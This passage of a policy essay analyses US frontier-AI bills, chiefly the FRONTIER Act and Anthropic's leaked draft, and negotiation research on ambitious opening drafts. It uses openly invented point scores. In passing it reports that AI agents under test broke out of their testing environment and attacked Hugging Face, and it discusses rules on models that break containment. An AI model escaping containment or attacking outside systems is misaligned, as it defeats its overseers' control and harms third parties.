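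| Auditor licensing | Licensed verifiers for large developers | Licensed verifiers for very large developers; unlicensed yearly auditors for large ones | No licence; evaluators certify themselves | Not reported; adds audits of AI systems that help build new models |
| Power to block a model | None in the Future of Privacy Forum's account | Commerce orders a halt, and courts review it afterwards | Commerce must first persuade a federal court | Not reported |
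| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Cover models that break containment and reach outside systems | Wider than in July |
| Status | Published, never filed | Filed | Leaked; the company plans revisions | Outline published, full text not released by 29 November |

As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. By 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Anthropic had promised a new version of its preemption clause.

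### When a federal law takes protection away

A federal law preempts state laws when it displaces them on the same matter. If Congress does nothing, SB 53 and the other state laws keep applying, so they are the no-law baseline for a federal bill. A federal statute that replaces them with weaker protections leaves the public worse off than no federal statute would.

Readers disagreed about whether the June draft would override important state laws. The Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it would not override recent ones such as Illinois's SB 315, a frontier AI bill that legislators had just passed. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the draft's preemption clause to affect those laws most, and DLA Piper also thought, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that it could preempt them. The wording better supports the view that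 the draft would preempt these laws, since it barred states from keeping such laws in effect as well as from passing new ones.

The wording of H.R. 9925 also leaves some doubt about whether it covers existing state laws. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a court might conclude that a law already in force isn't new. But the sponsors intended the clause to cover existing laws, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets.

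Whether H.R. 9925 would leave the public better protected than those state laws do depends on the provision:

- **Safety frameworks.** The duty to publish and follow a framework is much the same. The federal version is stronger in one respect, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for its contents.
- **Companies covered.** California and New York put their main duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The federal tests would add a laboratory that had earned $60 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years, and drop a company that earned $600 million a year but had spent only $900 million on AI in that time. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them.
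- **Incident reports.** The federal rule is stricter than California's on time (72 hours against 15 days) and stricter than both California's and New York's on theft, because a stolen model counts even if nobody has been hurt.
- **Audits.** The federal rules go further than any of the three states. Illinois requires outside audits of large developers but does not license the auditors, and California and New York require none. However, the clause would stop New York from adopting the yearly verification that Senator Gounardes proposed in May.
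- **Blocking a model.** None of the three state laws gives an official this power, so the federal order is a gain. H.R. 9925 also makes it the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.
- **Whistleblowers.** The June draft protected employees who reported violations, but H.R. 9925 has no such section. State whistleblower laws fall outside the three preempted subjects, so California's protections should survive.

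Preemption would start on the day the Act became law, but many of the duties replacing state rules would start later. Commerce would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The deadline for very large developers would fall a year after the first verifier was licensed, which could not happen until Commerce had written the licensing rules. The report with each new model would be the only main public disclosure due at once. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supported the bill, asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements were ready.

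Suppose we give each provision an invented number of points, counting only protection beyond what companies have already volunteered.

| | State laws now | H.R. 9925 in their place | Stronger state laws in 2029 | H.R. 9925 in 2029, with stronger state laws standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | 15 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Incident reports | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Audits | 5 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
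| Whistleblowers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Blocking a model | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 55 | 55 | 65 |

H.R. 9925 scores 25 points more than today's state laws once all its duties apply. In its first months it would score lower than they do, with 20 points against their 30, if the reports on new models are worth 5 points. The other 15 points are 5 for whistleblowers and 10 for the power to block a model.

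A weaker federal bill could make the loss permanent. If Congress matched the states on frameworks and incident reports, required no audits, gave nobody the power to block a model and still barred states from requiring audits, the total would be 25, which is 5 points below doing nothing. Measured against H.R. 9925, the law's dilution would be (55 − 25) / (55 − 30), or 120%. A figure above 100% means that the law scores lower than doing nothing.

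The gain from H.R. 9925 also shrinks if states would otherwise have gone further. If state laws would have been worth 55 points by 2029, H.R. 9925 adds nothing by then unless Commerce has tightened its rules. Under Trahan's November approach, which its supporters call floor preemption, the public gets whichever rule is stricter on each provision, so the total cannot fall below what the states provide.

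It does require someone to decide which rule is stricter, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. A state might set a 48-hour deadline for reports but count only incidents that injure someone. A federal rule with a 72-hour deadline that covers every theft would be slower but broader, so neither rule is clearly more protective.

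The state laws might not last even if Congress does nothing. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law already overrides some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither has the authority. The White House also wrote to Utah's Senate that it considered a frontier AI bill there "unfixable", and the bill died. But Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and the Utah bill's author plans to bring it back. The 30 points should be lower if an analyst expects the federal challenges to succeed, and higher if they expect more states to legislate.

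Industry groups count differently because they see having to follow several sets of rules as a cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that it attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's assumptions and does not measure safety, so it does not belong in the 30 points. It does help explain why companies are willing to accept federal duties in exchange for preemption.

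### The same law, weakened or strengthened

If Congress passed H.R. 9925 exactly as Obernolte filed it, the law could be measured against three baselines. On the same invented point scale, the June draft scores 40, Anthropic's draft 45 and Trahan's rewrite 70. The score for Trahan's rewrite is the least certain because its full text is unpublished.

| Text treated as the first draft | Score | Dilution of an enacted H.R. 9925 |
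|---|---|---|
| June discussion draft | 40 | −150% |
| H.R. 9925 as filed | 55 | 0% |
| Anthropic's draft | 45 | −67% |
| Trahan's rewrite | 70 | 37.5% |

The first introduced draft is H.R. 9925, since nobody filed the June draft and no legislator has filed Anthropic's. But unless enacted, H.R. 9925 will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If Trahan files her rewrite after that, it will have a new number and its own first draft, and a law identical to H.R. 9925 would look like a retreat from that draft. The two bills should count as one campaign, as SB 1047 and SB 53 do, because Trahan has openly presented the second as a revision of the first. Losing Obernolte would matter, but as a change in the bargaining within that campaign.

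The change from June to July is hard to score even on its own. Nat Purser of AVERI and Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, both praised the revision, Purser partly for its narrower preemption. The July preemption does cover a narrower subject, but it lasts indefinitely, whereas the June draft would have let states resume legislating three years after it became law. Someone who expects states to do little before 2029 and a great deal afterwards might reasonably prefer the June clause.

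Careless reporting could also distort the comparison. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that the Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year preemption provision in the FRONTIER Act. That provision was in the June draft. A reader who relied on the article would wrongly conclude that H.R. 9925 has an expiry date.

### What could pass in July and in December

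The sponsors of H.R. 9925 gave some indication of what they thought was achievable. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for a bill that "can actually pass this Congress and get signed into law". Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, mentioned that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. She was evidently referring to the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing.

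*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a summer of such incidents has since changed what Congress would accept, so federal bills should now be stronger than the July one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covered the leak in his newsletter thezvi, agrees. He says a power to halt a developer's internal use of a model, not only its public release, would once have been "a complete non-starter". He also cites as evidence Meta's withdrawal of $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterm elections.

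The timing of the shift is less clear than either writer suggests. H.R. 9925 already covered internal use in July, and Houchin's remark shows that the sponsors had the first of the summer's incidents in mind. The July text may therefore already reflect some of the shift. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy drew the same inference at the time, saying that the sponsors had been "watching the same news as the rest of us".

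The elections made the House likely to pass a stronger bill, but the bill would also have to get through the Senate and could face a veto. With 56 seats, Senate Democrats would need at least four Republicans to end debate. President Trump's administration asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

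Floor preemption makes those votes harder to get because preemption is the main thing a federal bill can offer companies, and a bill that leaves stronger state laws standing offers much less of it. Some members of Congress also have deep reservations about any AI bill that doesn't constrain regulation, according to Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Trahan's rewrite may be much stronger than any bill that could become law while Trump is president. If so, a weaker final law would not show that its supporters bargained badly.

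### Anthropic's draft

The leaked draft would require outside evaluators to check companies for catastrophic risk, as H.R. 9925 does, but without licences or federal standards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator. Hashim reports that the court would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

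Other critics thought the preemption clause was too broad. H.R. 9925 would bar states from imposing duties in three subject areas, but Anthropic's draft would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that this would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order restricting a frontier model. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI have already asked a court to stop further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist.

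Cimino replied that the draft translated Anthropic's published policy framework into legislative language, and that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices to get early feedback. It did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some ideas were too new to turn into law. He said the company would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut its models down. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, quotes the company's admission that the preemption wording was "not precise enough".

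Mowshowitz did not accept this defence. He argued that a bill in circulation is what its author is asking for, so legislators would treat the draft as a template or an anchor. He concluded that Anthropic must be content with a compromise along those lines. He added that the draft strengthens H.R. 9925 in some places and weakens it in others, and is weaker overall.

Cimino's account explains the draft's omissions better than its contents. A partial translation can leave out a policy on the pace of AI development without giving anything up. But the draft's provisions on evaluators and on blocking models are weaker than those in a bipartisan bill filed months earlier. Cimino had also said that Congress should override state law only for a very strong federal standard. The draft falls short by the company's own test, and Cimino partly concedes this by promising to revise the preemption clause.

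Cimino's defence is stronger on the power to block a model. He wanted a safeguard against abuse by the government, and compared the procedure to urgent cases in workplace safety. Mowshowitz answered that in those cases a court can order a halt before it notifies the employer, which would support a faster procedure than the draft's. H.R. 9925 addresses the same worry by letting Commerce act first and requiring it to justify the order afterwards. Anthropic may still have been right to worry, since Mowshowitz says the government has already taken down a model, Anthropic's Fable 5, in an ad hoc way.

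The draft was stronger than H.R. 9925 in some places. Hashim credits it with good rules on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. It would also let a court halt internal use, and Cimino says it requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The attack on Hugging Face would presumably have required such a report. Mowshowitz objects that the draft keeps California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, so a similar attack would not trigger anything. That is a fair criticism of the power to block models but, if Cimino is right, not of the reporting rule.

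### Whose ideal

Groups that all want strong AI regulation disagreed sharply about H.R. 9925 and its June predecessor. Bullock called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", while listing flaws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was less enthusiastic. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project opposed the June draft because it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". She thought it gave up child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws and got nothing in return. The draft's wording doesn't fully support that claim, because it spared general laws and rules on how companies offer AI products, though the Future of Privacy Forum expected disputes over borderline cases.

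These groups disagree about what the best law would contain, and only partly about how much to settle for. AVERI would accept preemption if the federal rules were ready first and could evolve. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and override only state rules that directly conflict with federal ones. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. The July clause comes fairly close to that division because it concerns catastrophic risk and leaves laws protecting minors in place, but it would bar the core of his own bill in Utah.

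They also want different things from auditors. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues that a competitive market of accountable verifiers will keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. Bullock's warning about cheap audits applies to such a market without licensing, so it conflicts with Fathom's position under Anthropic's draft but not under H.R. 9925. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asks for liability rules, which none of the four texts is known to provide. Anthropic says it is exploring ways for the government to adjust the pace of the whole industry.

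No single score for the advocates' ideal can represent all of these. If Bullock's ideal is H.R. 9925 with its flaws repaired, it might score 65 on the scale above, and an enacted H.R. 9925 would have a dilution of 10/35, or 29%. An advocate who wanted what the eight states have asked the court for would put the ideal far higher, perhaps at 130, which would give the same law a dilution of 75%. Haworth's objection does not fit on the scale, because she rejects exchanging state power for federal duties, however strong those duties are.

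## Do ambitious opening drafts produce stronger laws?

Sponsors have a reason to overreach strategically only if asking for more gets them more. If it does, a law much weaker than its first draft may be the product of good bargaining. Psychologists have tested large opening demands since the 1970s, mostly on students, passers-by and people playing buyer or seller in invented deals. Their experiments suggest that a large demand often improves the terms of an agreement but makes agreement less likely.

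### Returned concessions and anchors

A large opening demand could help through the "door-in-the-face" effect, in which people who refuse a large request become more likely to accept a smaller one. Robert Cialdini and colleagues, who described the effect in 1975, attributed it to reciprocity. Someone who asks for less seems to have made a concession, and the other person feels obliged to make one in return. A sponsor who drops a criminal penalty might win a committee's consent to audits in the same way.

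In one of the 1975 experiments, Cialdini's team asked 72 students at Arizona State University to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. Some students heard only this request. Others were first asked to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two hours a week for at least two years, and heard the zoo request after refusing. The rest first heard a different small request, to test whether asking twice was enough to make people agree.

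Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the experiment in Germany. Genschow's account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time?*, says that they approached 410 people on the University of Cologne's campus. Passages that a reader of the paper posted on Hypothesis (2021), a service for annotating web pages, give the share who agreed to the zoo trip in each study:

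| What people heard before the zoo request | Arizona, 1975 | Cologne, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| A large request, which they refused | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| Another small request | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Nothing | 33.3% | 37.9% |

If the three Arizona groups were the same size, the 1975 effect was five extra students out of 24. The Cologne study is larger and found a gain of 13 percentage points over asking for the zoo trip alone (p = 0.034). It excluded people who agreed to the large request, who were probably the most willing volunteers, so the true gain may be somewhat bigger. FORRT's atlas entry, *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, lists no other replication.

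The other way an ambitious draft might strengthen the final law is through anchoring. People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to end up closer to it than they otherwise would. According to one explanation, they adjust away from the number but stop at the first plausible value. According to another, the number draws their attention to facts that fit it, so a buyer who sees a townhouse listed at $750,000 notices the spacious garden and modern bathrooms. Similarly, critics who would have proposed a $1 million fine on their own might propose $10 million after seeing a first draft with a $30 million fine.

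Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, combined 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. A bill's sponsor always moves first, so the relevant comparison is between ambitious and moderate first offers. Ambitious first offers won better terms than moderate ones by 1.14 standard deviations, a large effect.

That figure is probably too high because journals publish significant results more readily than null ones. The researchers applied seven methods of detecting this bias. Three detected none in the comparison, but two others reduced the effect to 0.56 and 0.32, and the 0.56 was no longer statistically significant. A good opening also helped less when there were more issues to negotiate. Across all the results on terms, the average effect was 1.17 for a single issue and 0.71 for three or more.

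The researchers also ran two experiments of their own. In one, 1,052 people played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant who could pay at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million, and higher openings led to higher counteroffers. But buyers who saw higher prices reported thinking less about the plant's good points, which is the opposite of what the attention explanation predicts. The evidence for the effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for its cause. The seller was a script that rejected every counteroffer below its opening price, so the experiment did not test how people respond to concessions.

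### When a large demand backfires

In the same meta-analysis, ambitious offers led to more failed negotiations, by 0.42 standard deviations, and left the other party less satisfied, by 0.40. By the usual conversion, an effect of 0.42 would raise a failure rate of 20% to about 35%. These harms held up better than the benefits after correction for publication bias. But the evidence on failed deals is thin, coming from seven studies, all of negotiations over a single issue. In the two new experiments, the buyers' anger was the strongest explanation for why they expected no deal.

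Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School warns that the risk of a failed negotiation could outweigh the gains from an aggressive opening, according to *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. He notes that past research has sometimes excluded failed negotiations. Such studies leave out the cases in which an aggressive opening failed.

The door-in-the-face technique can also fail. University of Texas at Austin's *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) describes experiments in which half the participants refused an extreme charitable request before hearing a small one, such as donating $10. People who thought more abstractly were less likely than concrete thinkers to agree to the small request after refusing the extreme one. Both groups agreed at high rates when the researchers made only the small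 request. Erin Burgoon, a co-author, called the technique riskier than asking outright.

Agreement may also not lead to action. Researchers at the University at Buffalo found that the technique gets people to agree to donate but is far less successful at getting them to pay. Unlike a promise to donate, a signed law is binding on companies, but a legislature can still weaken or delay it later, as the EU did when it postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems.

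### From two bargainers to a legislature

The case for overreach is weaker for a bill than for a sale, partly because the sense of obligation behind the door-in-the-face effect arises between two people. A sponsor's concessions often go to someone other than the person whose approval the bill still needs. For example, the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 mostly won over Anthropic but not Governor Newsom.

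Each body that can block a bill adds a chance of failure. Suppose a bill must pass four such bodies, which decide independently, and each rejects a moderate draft 5% of the time. The moderate draft becomes law 81% of the time. If each body rejects an ambitious draft 10% of the time, that draft becomes law only 66% of the time.

Opponents of a bill can campaign publicly against its first draft, and a company or member of Congress that has condemned the bill loses face by endorsing a later version. Participants in the laboratory experiments did not have to take back a public refusal. SB 1047's perjury clause, which had little legal effect, may have lost the bill support that removing the clause did not win back.

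Anchoring probably carries over best to numerical provisions, such as fines, deadlines and thresholds. It is less clear what it would mean to anchor on a duty to take reasonable care. Opponents can set anchors too, as Governor Hochul may have done by proposing low fines in New York.

Sponsors also meet the same people every session, whereas 357 of the 374 results in the meta-analysis come from one-off dealings and 366 come from laboratories, classrooms or hypothetical scenarios. IMD's *The start of the deal*, which presents the same research to managers, warns that negotiators who win aggressively can damage their reputation and lose future opportunities. If a committee learns that a senator always asks for 20 points more than he needs, it will discount his next draft by 20 points, and he will gain nothing from padding. If it applies the same discount to everyone, a sponsor who asks for exactly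 what she needs will get less than that, so she has to pad as well.

Repeated dealings might help a sponsor by making a smaller second request easier to accept. SB 1047 and SB 53 together look like the zoo experiment, since Newsom refused a large request from Wiener and accepted a smaller one a year later. But people who use the technique usually make the smaller request immediately, and Newsom had other reasons to sign SB 53, including an expert report he had commissioned. There is also no sign that Wiener expected the veto.

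### Evidence from lawmaking itself

Legislators may ask for more than they privately want, but this exaggeration is hard to measure because researchers mostly observe only what they ask for. The data in *Information or Context*, by Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, illustrate the problem. The three political scientists interviewed European Commission officials about 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010. The officials identified 112 disputed issues and, for each one, placed the Commission and the active lobby groups on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more regulation.

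In 30% of cases, the officials put the Commission between 95 and 100. The Commission may have asked for more than it wanted because it knew that governments and the Parliament would amend its text, or it may have wanted those rules. Bernhagen and colleagues say that a proposal shows the Commission's position, which may differ from its preferences. They also argue that the Commission tries to write proposals that the other two institutions will approve, which gives it a reason for restraint.

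Two researchers checked 263 of the officials' placements against lobby groups' written submissions and found close agreement, so the officials probably didn't misremember. The groups may still have exaggerated, because a group that overstated its demands in meetings would presumably have done the same in writing.

The state AI bills offer slight evidence against opening with an ambitious draft. SB 1047 had the most demanding first draft and never became law, while SB 53's first substantive draft required little and grew into a law. The RAISE Act started out far more demanding than SB 53 and ended up slightly more demanding. Three bills can't settle the question, especially since SB 53 might have fared worse if SB 1047 hadn't come before it.

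### A stronger law with more dilution

Even if overreach works, it makes dilution against the first draft a bad guide to the result. In the invented bill from the beginning, having no law scores 10 points and the attainable text scores 50. If an ambitious draft scoring 90 ended as a law scoring 45, and a moderate draft scoring 70 ended as a law scoring 40, the ambitious draft would produce the stronger law despite losing more points.

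| | Ambitious draft | Moderate draft |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 90 | 70 |
| Final law | 45 | 40 |
| Raw draft-to-final loss | 45 | 30 |
| Dilution against the first draft | 56% | 50% |
| Dilution against the attainable text | 12.5% | 25% |
| Gain over no law | 35 | 30 |

The ambitious draft produces the stronger law but scores worse on both measures that use the first draft as the baseline. An advocacy group that ranked sponsors by how much of their drafts survived would reward the sponsor of the weaker law. Measuring dilution against the attainable text ranks the two laws correctly.

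The table assumes that both bills pass. If the moderate draft has an 80% chance of becoming law and the ambitious one 65%, as in the conversion from the meta-analysis, the expected gains are:

moderate: 0.80 × 30 = 24 points

ambitious: 0.65 × 35 = 22.75 points

The moderate draft is then slightly better. With these laws, the ambitious draft needs at least about a 69% chance of passing to do as well, which is six-sevenths of the moderate draft's chance.

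The answer also depends on what follows a failure. California enacted SB 53 after SB 1047 failed, so a defeat may only delay a law. If a failed bill leads to a later law worth a gain of 10 points, the expected gain is 26 points for the moderate draft and 26.25 for the ambitious one, which is practically equal. A sponsor who expects a second chance can therefore risk a bolder draft than one who doesn't. That expectation would be harder to justify in Congress, where the next chance may be years away or come under different leadership.

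### Softening before introduction

Sponsors can also negotiate before filing. Suppose the same sponsors write a private text worth 80, show it to the companies it would regulate, cut it to 40 and file that version, which passes without amendment. The raw loss and the dilution against the first filed draft are both zero, although the law is weaker than the one that began at 90. Measured from the private text, dilution is 40/70, or 57%, but only people who saw that text could calculate it.

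Clearing a draft in advance can be good bargaining. If it raises the chance of passage to 95%, the expected gain is 28.5 points, more than either public strategy achieves when a defeat leads to nothing. But outsiders can't tell whether the sponsors gave up provisions that could have passed.

Bernhagen and colleagues offer indirect evidence of how much happens at this stage. They asked the officials to rate each lobby group's technical knowledge of a proposal from 0 to 4, measured how far the group's position was from the Commission's, and grouped lobbyists with similar positions into sides. For each extra point of knowledge held by a side's best-informed member, positions were about 7.6 points closer to the Commission's.

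In the analysis of individual groups, knowledge made a difference only if the department in charge was a natural ally, such as the environment department for an environmental group. For those groups, each extra point of knowledge was associated with a distance about 5 points smaller. Having an ally in charge made no difference by itself.

Well-informed groups may hold positions close to the Commission's because they shaped the draft. If they wanted weaker rules, that would mean the draft was softened before it was introduced. But Bernhagen and colleagues warn that a group whose position is close to a policy-maker's has not necessarily influenced them. The group may have been lucky, or officials may have sought out experts who already agreed with them. The study also compares groups' positions with the finished proposal, not an earlier draft, so it cannot measure how much the text was weakened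 before introduction.

Business groups' positions were about 16 points further from the Commission's than other groups' positions were, after allowing for knowledge and friendly departments. This may overstate the gap, because groups that already like a proposal may not bother to lobby on it. Still, the result counts against the idea that industry routinely writes the rules, and it does not support the assumption that the Commission's drafts start out close to what companies want.

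The findings on knowledge may matter more for AI than for most subjects, because frontier developers know things about their own models that legislative staff cannot easily check. If a bill's first draft resembles what the companies already do, that is a reason to look for earlier versions, including leaked texts, outlines that sponsors circulated, and written submissions that groups made while officials were drafting.

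### Signs that a draft was padded

Testimony from the people who wrote the draft would be the most direct evidence of overreach, but its value depends on when they gave it and to whom. During a campaign, sponsors have to insist that they need every provision, because opponents won't concede anything in exchange for one they know the sponsors would drop. Afterwards, sponsors may tell reporters that the lost provisions never mattered, which makes them look like good negotiators, or tell supporters that they fought for every line. Private documents from the drafting stage would be better evidence than any interview, but they rarely become public, and a sponsor who wanted to mislead later readers could leave out any plan to trade provisions away.

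What sponsors say when they introduce a bill can also be informative. Representative Subramanyam said he wanted a version of the FRONTIER Act that could pass the current Congress. That counts a little against padding, but sponsors of a padded bill would say the same.

Another sign of padding is that the sponsors gave up a provision without a fight, as happened with SB 1047's perjury clause. But sponsors may also give way quickly because the provision was a mistake, the opponent was too strong, or the fight happened in private. Sponsors who pad skilfully will pretend to resist so that the concession seems valuable.

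A provision that sponsors drop is not always padding. The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act dropped audits from the bill in June 2025, but Gounardes's bill of May 2026 would bring back a form of audit, so the loss in 2025 was evidently real.

Comparing a sponsor's bills in this way is probably the best available test, because filing a provision again takes time and political capital. It can also show whether a bill was softened before it was introduced. For example, Trahan's November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would let stronger state laws stand. If she already wanted that in July, she and Obernolte had conceded it by the time they filed the first version. However, she may have changed her mind during a summer of AI incidents.

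The test has other weaknesses. A provision that never returns wasn't necessarily padding, since a sponsor may stop asking for something after a veto. Wiener left the duty of reasonable care out of SB 53, perhaps because he cared little for it or perhaps because he had learned what Newsom would refuse. A sponsor who pads every bill in the same way will also look sincere, because his requests are consistent.

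These signs are too weak to show whether a whole draft was padded, but an analyst can apply them to each provision and include the uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose that up to 20 of the ambitious draft's 90 points may have been padding. Without that padding, the draft would have scored between 70 and 90, so the law that scored 45 was diluted by between 36% and 50%.

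## Estimating the strongest text that could have passed

Padding in a first draft matters less if the sponsors end up with the strongest law that could have passed. Judging the sponsors therefore requires an estimate of what that law would have been. A model from political economy makes this idea precise and helps an analyst decide which facts to look for.

### A ceiling set by one decisive vote

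*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local referendums on public spending, such as school budgets. An official who wants the largest possible budget makes one proposal, and voters either accept it or get an amount the law fixes in advance. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) applies the same model to a legislature that sends a bill to an executive with a veto.

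For an AI bill, suppose that one legislator's vote decides the outcome. She would most like a law of strength m, and without a law the strength is q. She dislikes a text more the further it is from m, so she accepts any bill that is no further from m than q is. If q is below m, the strongest bill she accepts lies as far above m as q lies below it:

ceiling = m + (m − q) = 2m − q

In the running example, q is 10. If m is 30, the ceiling is 50, the strength of the attainable text. The vetoer would much prefer a law of 30, but the sponsors don't offer it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyzes the case where q is zero: a proposer who knows the vetoer's ideal proposes exactly twice that, and the vetoer ends up no better off than with no law. If q is at or above m, she rejects every bill that would strengthen the rules.

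When several people can block a bill, each has a ceiling and the lowest one applies.

| Who can block the bill | m | q | Ceiling | Dilution of a final law of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | 30 | 10 | 50 | 25% |
| Legislator and governor | 30 and 25 | 10 | 40 | 0% |
| Legislator, with better protection if the bill fails | 30 | 20 | 40 | 0% |

In the second row, the sponsors lost nothing they could have won, even if their first draft scored 90 and the legislature would have accepted 50. In the third row, each point of protection that exists without the law lowers the ceiling by a point, because the legislator has less to fear from voting no. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing this in Oregon, where a school district could raise a sum based on a 1916 figure without a vote. They predicted that, other things being equal, districts with a low figure would now spend more, because their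 voters faced a worse result if they voted no.

The formula also gives a minimum m for anyone who accepts a law of strength F, which is (F + q) / 2. On the illustrative scale, SB 53 had already raised q, New York's no-law score, from 20 to 45 when Governor Hochul accepted a RAISE Act scored at 50, so her m was at least 47.5. If q had still been 20, she would have accepted any law up to at least 75, more than the 65 that the legislature had passed. On these invented numbers, the sponsors would have gotten their whole bill if she had not taken six months to decide. The model probably exaggerates the effect of the wait, because Hochul may have wanted a law that strong partly because California had already acted.

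### What happens when the assumptions fail

Rosenthal wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Its predictions depend on each participant's preferences, what each participant knows, the rules of procedure and how far ahead voters look.

The formula assumes that a text 20 points too strong is exactly as bad as one 20 points too weak. Romer and Rosenthal's own results do not require this assumption. If a governor minds each point of excess twice as much as each point of shortfall, perhaps because he fears that companies will leave, his ceiling is 40 when m is 30 and q is 10.

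The model also assumes that every text can be placed on one line from weak to strong. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption and lets the person who controls the agenda make a series of proposals, each designed to beat the result of the last vote. When policies can vary in enough ways, she gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, so the ceiling disappears. The result applies to bodies that decide by voting, where she can win over a different majority each time. She cannot get around a governor whose consent she always needs, so the ceiling set by a governor should be more reliable than the one set by a committee.

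Sponsors rarely know m, and *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* and similar work start from that uncertainty. Suppose the governor's m is equally likely to be 25 or 30, with q at 10. A bill of 40 passes either way and gains 30 points. A bill of 50 passes half the time, for an expected gain of 20, so a sensible sponsor offers 40. If m was actually 30, the law is 10 points below what could have passed, although nobody bargained badly. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) examines a way around the problem, in which the proposer offers a menu of versions and lets the vetoer choose.

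The vetoer may not know m either. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) models a case in which neither side knows m and the proposer can commission information about it. Governor Newsom's expert group may have provided such information for SB 53. He vetoed SB 1047 before the group had reported, so using what he signed in 2025 to estimate the ceiling for 2024 may attribute to him views he had not yet formed.

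Finally, the model allows only one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If sponsors can come back with another bill, a governor may veto one that she prefers to having no law, in the hope of getting a better one. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) studies this incentive. A veto is therefore weak evidence that a bill was above the ceiling. The result also depends on who makes the last offer. A governor with an m of 25 would accept 40 from the legislature, but if she can make the final proposal, she will offer 25, and legislators facing a q of 10 will accept it. In New York, where the two sides negotiate after the bill has passed, the result could fall anywhere between those figures.

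### Votes, threats and sponsors' accounts

In the model, the strongest bill that could pass leaves the decisive legislator indifferent, so it should pass narrowly. A lopsided vote therefore suggests that a stronger bill could have passed. But a vote is evidence only about the people who cast it. Utah's House Bill 286 (HB 286), for example, received a unanimous vote in committee but was never voted on again.

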